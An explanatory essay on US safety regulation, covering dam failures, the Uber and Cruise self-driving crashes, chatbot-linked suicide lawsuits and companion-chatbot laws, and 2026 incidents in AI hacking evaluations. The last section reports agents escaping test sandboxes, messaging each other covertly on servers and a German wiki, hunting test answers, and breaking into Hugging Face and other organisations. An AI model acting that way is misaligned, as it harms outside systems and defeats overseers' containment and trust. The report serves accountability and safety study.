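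Authorisation for the national dam safety programme lapsed in 2023, and Congress renewed it in January 2025 to run through 2028. Two months later, the American Society of Civil Engineers gave the country's dams a D+.

A dam can also pass from one regulator to another with its faults unrepaired. In 2018 the federal commission revoked the hydroelectric licence of Edenville Dam in Michigan because the owner had failed for years to enlarge its spillways. Authority over the dam then passed to the state, which had a less demanding flood standard. The dam collapsed in May 2020, and about 10,000 people had to leave their homes.

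## Deaths and injuries involving self-driving cars

The United States already regulated cars when a self-driving test car first killed a pedestrian, in 2018. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and regulate how people use the roads. This division doesn't suit a self-driving car, because the software that drives it is part of the vehicle. In Arizona, where the crash happened, neither NHTSA nor the state was checking how well the software drove. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't impose them.

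### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car had approached at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

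| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Prediction or action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the way; plan to steer around it |
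| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the way; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm; plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. The software's designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to watch for them.

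Uber's engineers added the one-second wait because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software could check the hazard and Vasquez could react, but the system did not alert her. After that, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if this could still prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe.

The car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, 1.2 seconds before impact, and the recorded speeds put it about 22 metres from the point of impact. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. By this rough calculation, the car needed about 27 metres at the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, and about 21 metres at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, the rate Tempe police thought the Volvo could manage on that road.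 Brakes take a moment to build up force, so even at the harder rate the car would probably still have hit her, but slowly.

### What was missing at Uber

The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving, leaving Vasquez to intervene in an emergency. She was looking down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and the phone was streaming a television show, according to her phone records. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. NTSB investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

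Investigators were also very critical of Uber. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, yet about five months before the crash Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the video. In the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.

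Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also had the safety manager's duties. As at Mulholland's bureau, nobody independent of the project was responsible for questioning it.

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day and commissioned internal and outside reviews. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car now had two operators and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber now kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and had removed the one-second wait. In Uber's own simulation, software from September 2018 detected Herzberg in time and avoided the crash.

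Although no law required it, the company also set up a safety department separate from its development and testing teams and hired people with long experience in safety management to run it, including one from aviation. Another developer has since acquired the unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, so even a thorough reform inside one company may not last.

### Who was prosecuted

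Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons in her short letter.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber had made such a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although most of the safety board's criticisms concerned Uber's management.

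### The expert panel that Arizona didn't create

Less than three weeks before the crash, Arizona's governor had ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to file a short statement about safety and legal compliance. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it filed nothing. Arizona relied on that operator, much as California's 1917 dam law had relied on a city's own engineers.

The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg died. But he did not change the general rules, and in late 2019 any other company could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

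The NTSB recommended that Arizona require a safety plan from every developer and have "a task group of experts" evaluate it before granting a permit. This proposal came closer to a specialist requirement than any other that followed the crash, but it did not specify what kind of experts. The board also wanted NHTSA to require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, and to judge whether they were adequate. Only 16 companies had filed one, while 62 held testing permits in California.

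NHTSA (2020) refused, replying that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information. The lack of consensus was a real difficulty, but it didn't have to prevent action. California began reviewing the dams of big cities in 1929 even though engineers still disagreed about how to calculate uplift.

In April 2026, more than six years after the recommendations, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed NHTSA's response as unacceptable and Arizona's as awaited.

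Pennsylvania did more, publishing testing guidance in July 2018. Officials told NTSB investigators that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. Anyone testing above 25 mph had to put a second operator in the front or give a single operator extra training. Companies didn't have to apply for a permit, but all six testing in the state did, partly because it served as a stamp of approval.

### The order to report crashes

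In June 2021 NHTSA ordered the companies that make or operate automated vehicles to report crashes if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The main triggers for a report are simpler than the thresholds in frontier AI laws. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* summarises them as a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag going off, or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist. At first companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update after ten.

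NHTSA has amended the order three times, most recently in April 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes and no longer have to report some minor crashes. According to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), the agency's chief counsel said the aim was to let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process". The order remained in force in 2026.

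The Tempe crash is at most part of the reason for this order. The order came three years later and also covers ordinary cars with driver-assistance features like Tesla's Autopilot, which was in use during a fatal crash as early as 2016. The order also falls well short of what the safety board had asked for, because it requires companies to report crashes but not to show beforehand that their testing is safe.

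### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the impact as a side collision and didn't detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was critically injured but survived.

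Cruise might have recovered from the crash if it had described it fully. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees briefed NHTSA by video the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a recording, but technical problems kept the crucial part from showing. The one-day report they sent that afternoon also omitted the dragging. They gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the written account, even in the ten-day report.

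State officials had the same complaint. On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits, one for testing and one for public service. In its order, the DMV objected that Cruise had not disclosed the pullover manoeuvre at a meeting on October 3. Cruise could still test with a human safety driver.

The financial penalties were small for a company of this kind:

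- NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).
- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the terms. It had to run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year.
- California's utilities commission, which shares authority over robotaxis with the DMV, brought its own case. Fortune (2024) put the possible fine at $1.5 million and Cruise's opening offer at $75,000.

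Losing the permits did far more damage to Cruise. Its chief executive and other senior people left, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024, less than a month after the criminal settlement, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited cost and competition, so the crash wasn't the only reason.

Cruise had also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intent to deceive them, CBT News reported. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of filing a false record with intent to obstruct the federal investigation. The charge and the firm's conclusion don't flatly contradict each other, because the charge was about a written report and the conclusion was about briefings the day after the crash. But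 the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report didn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. It's therefore hard to call the review independent, even though an outside firm conducted it.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own new cars as meeting federal standards, and there is no equivalent of California's State Engineer. The standards don't yet cover how well an automated system drives.

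Many federal safety standards assume that a car has a steering wheel and pedals, so a company that wants to omit them may need an exemption. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reported that Zoox received the first commercial exemption in July 2026. NHTSA has proposed changing six standards so that cars without manual controls can comply. Its head said in early December that the final rules would come soon, according to *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

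In September NHTSA asked Tesla why it had certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without seeking an exemption. Tesla had until October 30 to answer. No outcome had been made public by early December, and the company was still introducing the car in new cities.

NHTSA is also working on its first standard for how automated cars drive, and has begun trial tests at intersections with several developers. The standard could eventually become a real test of competence, but an OMB entry lists the planned rule as still at the stage of seeking public comment.

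The states decide who may operate on their roads. Some require developers to show how they will manage risk before testing, but many don't.

### Reporting duties instead of specialists

Neither crash led to a federal rule requiring companies to have a specific kind of safety expert. Uber hired safety specialists voluntarily. The criminal settlement required Cruise to have a compliance programme for only three years, and it did not apply to other companies.

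Federal rules also don't require a certified safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. UL 4600, an industry standard for writing safety cases, was close to approval in 2019. It was meant for finished self-driving cars, and the NTSB didn't expect it to give full guidance on testing like Uber's in Tempe.

The permit conditions that mattered most in the Cruise case predated the crash. California had regulated the testing of automated cars since 2014 and driverless operation since 2018, and its rules already let the DMV suspend a permit immediately over an "unreasonable risk to public safety".

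### Why one victim was enough

California removed Cruise's driverless cars from its roads 22 days after a single injury. After the St. Francis Dam failed, the state took seventeen months to act because the legislature first had to pass a law, whereas officials in 2023 already had the authority. They also didn't need to settle whether driverless cars were generally safer than human drivers, because Cruise had withheld information they needed to judge the risk.

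A permanent investigator also helped. Congress had set up the NTSB in 1967, its staff knew how to investigate crashes, and Uber gave them the car's data and videos. The St. Francis inquiries had much less evidence. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* (Koopman) that the board's recommendations are valuable even when regulators ignore them, because they record what the industry should be doing.

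But these powers may also have made new rules less likely. Arizona and California could each act against the company involved, so they had less reason to change the rules for other companies. By contrast, punishing Los Angeles after the St. Francis failure would not have given California any authority over other cities' dams.

Investigators can also open a case when nobody has been hurt. In 2026 the NTSB was investigating incidents in which Waymo robotaxis had passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, including one in January that involved no crash.

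## Suicides linked to chatbots and the laws that followed

The United States has no permanent investigator for chatbots like the NTSB for crashes, so most of what the public knows about suicides linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits. These give a partial picture because families choose which messages to quote and companies answer through their lawyers. None of the main cases had reached a verdict by early December 2026, but by then developers had changed their products and several states had passed laws.

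### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a companion chatbot on Character.AI. Companion chatbots are programs that play a friend, partner or fictional character. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) lists negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and product liability among her claims. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective goods.

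Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Google denied any role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims against both companies proceed, an important win for Garcia. She treated the chatbot app as a product, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). But she was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and she said only that she was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage. Headlines about "product, not speech" overstated the ruling.

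The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with those of four other families, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury considered whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

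### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents allege that he came to confide in the chatbot and that it discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a suicide note. They blame OpenAI's design choices, including a memory that stored personal details, a human-like manner and a tendency to agree with the user. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring systems tracked his decline but never stopped the conversations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the suit also alleges that OpenAI could automatically block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for self-harm.

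Two parts of the complaint resemble the remedies that followed the St. Francis failure. The Raines argue that OpenAI was in effect practising psychology without a licence, because ChatGPT used a therapist's methods on a minor. They also ask the court to order quarterly audits by an independent monitor, along with age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods.

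OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company told the court that Raine had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

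Both sides could be right about the referrals. The Raines say in their own complaint that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis information but then carried on answering. If the conversation continued each time, the number of referrals is weak evidence that the safeguard worked.

### The later suits

Seven more people or families sued OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that it had rushed out its GPT-4o model with too little safety testing (Axios, *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health*, 2025). In February 2026 a California judge grouped twelve cases, including Raine, into one proceeding and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). In July the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect at least 50 suits, up from about two dozen. Swift thought the litigation could last years (*OpenAI,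 Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

Many of the people in these cases were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages in five of the wrongful death claims as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Age limits and parental controls would not have helped the three adults.

Other suits raise different legal questions:

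- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. One case, in state court, asks whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and another, in federal court, whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the second case while the first went ahead, the Daily Journal (2026) reported.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes this as a claim of practising medicine without a licence.
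- Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, died after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), say that he had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. If that holds up, OpenAI will find it harder to point to earlier risk factors, as it did with Raine. Habib's family lives in Lebanon, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports, yet they have sued in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

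State governments then sued OpenAI too. Florida filed in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed a suit on October 14. Their main charge is deception. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states say OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe and collected children's data without proper consent. A state suing over misleading claims may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

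OpenAI responded that it had already built protections for teenagers and wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The suits followed an $18 billion settlement in August between Meta and nearly every state over children's safety on social media. The coalition against OpenAI has eight attorneys general so far, all but one of them Republicans, compared with the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

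### What the developers changed

Some safeguards came before any of these suits. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to refer people to help. Most protections specifically for minors came later.

| Date | Developer | Change | Legal pressure by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Stricter model settings for minors; a reminder after an hour of use | Announced the day Garcia's suit became public |
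| March 2025 | Character.AI | Weekly activity summaries for parents | Garcia and a second suit, in Texas |
| Early August 2025 | OpenAI | Break reminders; plans for an expert advisory group | Three weeks before Raine |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts if a teenager seems to be in distress | A month after Raine |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Council of eight outside experts on well-being | Raine; a federal inquiry |
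| November 2025 | Character.AI | No open-ended chats for under-18s | Several suits; a federal inquiry |
| January 2026 | OpenAI | Software that estimates whether a user is under 18 | Raine and at least seven more suits |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens, a package of stronger limits and parental controls | Dozens of suits, including Florida's |

The order of events doesn't prove that the suits caused the changes. OpenAI published a post about planned safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and some of that work must have started earlier. It had introduced break reminders before their suit, though after Garcia's. But Character.AI gave up part of its business when it made the biggest change, banning open-ended chats for minors, and it is hard to see why it would have done that in 2025 without the lawsuits and the prospect of new laws.

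OpenAI also developed its changes with physicians, psychologists and other mental health professionals, according to Hooper Lundy's *First Lawsuits Related to Impact of Chatbots on Mental Health* (2025). Its advisory council has no power to decide, and OpenAI said that it remained responsible for its own decisions. The company chose the council's members and can ignore their recommendations, just as Mulholland could choose which geologists to consult and ignore their advice.

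### The companion chatbot laws

New York passed the first law on companion chatbots in May 2025 as part of its budget. California's Senate Bill 243 followed in October, nearly a year after Garcia sued.

| | New York | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Telling users they are not talking to a person | At the start, and every three hours of continued use | Whenever a reasonable person could be misled; always for known minors |
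| Suicidal users | The operator must have a protocol with reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service | The operator must have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer users to a crisis service, and must publish it |
| Extra duties for minors | None | A break reminder every three hours; measures against sexual content; a warning that the product may not suit some minors |
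| Reports | None | Yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |

Most of the duties toward minors in California's law apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages has fewer obligations. The legislature also dropped an earlier provision for regular third-party audits, the closest thing in the bill to independent review. The final law requires operators to measure suicidal thinking by evidence-based methods but does not require them to employ a clinician to do it.

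On the day he signed the bill, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter one that would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other harms. He feared that it would amount to a ban on minors using such tools. He also signed a bill that bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Washington and Oregon passed their own companion chatbot laws in 2026, effective January 2027.

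In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. A month later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The state laws have changed developers' obligations more, because an order to provide information creates no lasting duty.

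### Illinois reserves therapy for licensed people

Illinois went further in one narrow area, therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health.

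Licensed therapists can still use AI for administrative work, and for tasks such as keeping records if they review the results. If they record or transcribe a session for this, the client must first agree in writing. But they may not let AI do any of the following:

- make therapeutic decisions on its own
- communicate with clients as a therapist would
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved
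- detect emotions or mental states

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which licenses therapists, can investigate violations and impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each, depending on the harm and the circumstances. A penalty of that size could ruin a small app but would matter little to OpenAI unless the department counted each conversation as a separate violation. It is unclear whether the department has fined anyone yet.

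This act is the closest American AI law comes to requiring specialists, but it resembles California's 1929 registration of engineers more than the state's dam law. It restricts who may perform a task, but doesn't require a developer to have a psychologist examine a chatbot before releasing it.

The act also might not have covered Setzer or Raine, even if they had lived in Illinois, because neither was using a product sold as therapy. It exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot would probably argue that it doesn't offer therapy. The state could answer that the act defines therapy by what a service does, not by what its maker calls it. Until a court rules on the question, the easiest way for a company to comply is to change its advertising.

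Nevada passed a similar restriction in June 2025, with fines of up to $15,000. A Utah law passed that year allows mental health chatbots but regulates their advertising and use of data. It also gives a supplier a defence against certain claims of unlicensed practice if the supplier files and follows a safety policy. The policy must describe, among other things, how licensed therapists take part in developing and reviewing the product. I think this is closer to putting a geologist on a dam than the Illinois ban is, because the expert helps shape the design. However, a supplier that doesn't want the defence doesn't have to involve a therapist.

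### Why single deaths moved legislators

The suicides linked to chatbots happened one at a time and in different states, unlike the deaths at St. Francis, but they still led legislators to act quickly. California's companion chatbot law took effect 22 months after Setzer died, compared with 17 months between the dam's failure and the dam law.

One reason is that the public knew who the victims were. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will give generously to save one particular child but resist a tax that would save a larger number of unidentified people. Garcia spoke for the California bill at legislative hearings, and in September 2025 she and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. They could also quote from the conversations, which anyone could read and form an opinion about, whereas after most accidents experts have to reconstruct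 what happened.

It also helped that the best-known victims were children. Fortune (2026) cites experts who think teenagers may be especially vulnerable because they can struggle to understand a chatbot's limits, and because isolation and mental illness have become more common among the young. Politicians who disagree about AI can agree on protecting children. Democrats run New York and California, while Republicans brought most of the state suits.

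Most of the necessary law already existed, too. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how plaintiffs have applied familiar doctrines such as negligence and strict product liability to conversations with chatbots. States had just used their consumer protection laws successfully against Meta. Illinois had licensed therapists for decades, so it could extend an existing rule to software and have an existing department enforce it. None of this required legislators to understand how a language model works.

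Showing a crisis line's number or a reminder to take a break also costs a developer very little, which helps explain why these duties passed and the audits did not.

The deaths only partly explain the laws. Illinois enacted its law before the Raines sued, with the backing of the state's social workers, who had good reason to worry about patients but also an interest in reserving therapy for licensed practitioners. The hillside landslides that led California to license geologists are a closer parallel than St. Francis, because there too a series of smaller losses combined with concern about unqualified people doing the work.

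### Is there good evidence that chatbots caused the deaths?

People who are already suicidal may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, so a troubling conversation before a death doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. OpenAI makes this argument about Raine, and its usage figures offer some support for it. In October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week.

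A rough calculation shows how little a few dozen cases can tell us about the overall effect. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides among them every year even if the chatbot had no effect at all. If it raised the rate by 1 percent, there would be about 720 more deaths, and if it lowered the rate by 1 percent, about 720 fewer. National statistics would probably show neither. (Users differ from the world's population in age and wealth, so the true baseline could be quite different.)

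The Raines don't have to settle that question. They need to show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in one death, but it need not be the only factor. A chatbot could comfort most of the distressed people who use it and still have given one boy information it should have withheld. The messages are much better evidence of whether this happened than population statistics are, although a jury would need to see the whole record and not just the passages each side prefers.

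Legislators can reasonably accept an even lower standard of proof. A duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line makes sense even if chatbots have caused no deaths, because such users need help anyway. The evidence matters more for restrictive measures, such as keeping all minors off companion chatbots, since some minors may find the conversations helpful.

California requires chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number will rise if more users are in distress, but also if the software gets better at detecting them, so an increase would not establish that distress has become more common.

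## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and what developers changed

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each admitted that their AI agents had broken into computers without the owners' permission. Nobody died. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own reports, which are more detailed than the lawsuits over chatbots but just as partial. Anthropic retracted part of its first report within six weeks.

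Most of the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, which developers run before release to find out what a model could do if misused. In the usual format, capture the flag, an agent must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Testers switch off the filters that normally stop a model from hacking, so they depend on the sandbox to keep it away from real systems.

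### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible and had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym inside the company.

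The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026.

- On May 12 an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server that stored software packages. Agents that should have been working alone went on to exchange messages there.
- On May 26 an agent reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to close off. An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access in late May, but the managers who handled the next problem didn't understand their significance.
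- On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the hacking tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.
- From July 10 agents worked their way into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data.
- On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI to the agents, which by then also had full control of one of its own research clusters. It connected them to Hugging Face the next day.

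The agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one the models had solved before ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47). Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader would accept, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

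Some agents refused to take part. One paused because Hugging Face was outside its task, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. Anthropic started on July 23, found signs of trouble that day and had identified three break-ins by July 24, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). More disclosures followed over the next eight weeks.

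| Whose agents | What they did | When | When the developer or tester knew | When the public knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | July | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Targeted real people and accounts during a UK government test | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 |
| OpenAI | Broke into a website during an outside firm's test | Not stated | July 29 | August 4 |
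| Meta | Broke into one company | Not stated | Not stated | August 5 |
| OpenAI | Took over a German wiki | About two months, into June | Weeks earlier, according to employees | Early September |
| Anthropic | A fourth break-in | January | August or early September | September 9 |
| Google | Broke into three companies | May | End of July | September 18 |
| OpenAI | Entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | Not stated | Late September |

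Google's silence is the hardest to excuse. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and decided that they didn't require public disclosure. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026) reports that Google confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Until then, Google had looked better than its rivals because it was one of the only AI labs that hadn't disclosed a security lapse.

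Outsiders found several of OpenAI's incidents first. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a largely dormant German programming wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after a Reuters story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees' accusation was about executives.

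Transluce, a research lab, identified three more attempts by OpenAI's agents in May and June. The targets were an Australian government health website, a university library in New Mexico and a public data site. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes the lab as finding "no evidence of exploitation" at any of them. The Australian target may or may not have been the Medicare portal, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an agent had infiltrated. The portal held only aggregate figures, and the government said no personal information was involved.

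### Why the counts differ

Anthropic's count rose from three to four because its first search was incomplete. That search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of records that staff found in August while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those records included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the fourth case a week after Congressman Greg Casar asked in a letter whether the company could now say that the first three were the only ones (Casar, 2026).

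The four cases took place in seven test runs, because one model attacked the same company in four of them. Anthropic counts the UK government test separately. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of a single line of activity by one agent, so they could fairly be counted as one incident, as 10 (one per run) or as 19 (one per action).

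Adding up the victims reported by each company may also count some of them more than once. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a test whose fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the firm that ran the test says models from several customers attacked the same site.

*Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had 30 entries in October, going back to 2022, but these include deleted files and unauthorised payments as well as break-ins.

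### Irregular, the outside specialist

Irregular, a security-testing company based in Tel Aviv, ran the tests in which agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations, as well as one of OpenAI's tests. Investors valued the company at $450 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. Anthropic says it uses such firms to run a wider range of tests than it could build itself and to get an independent view of its models.

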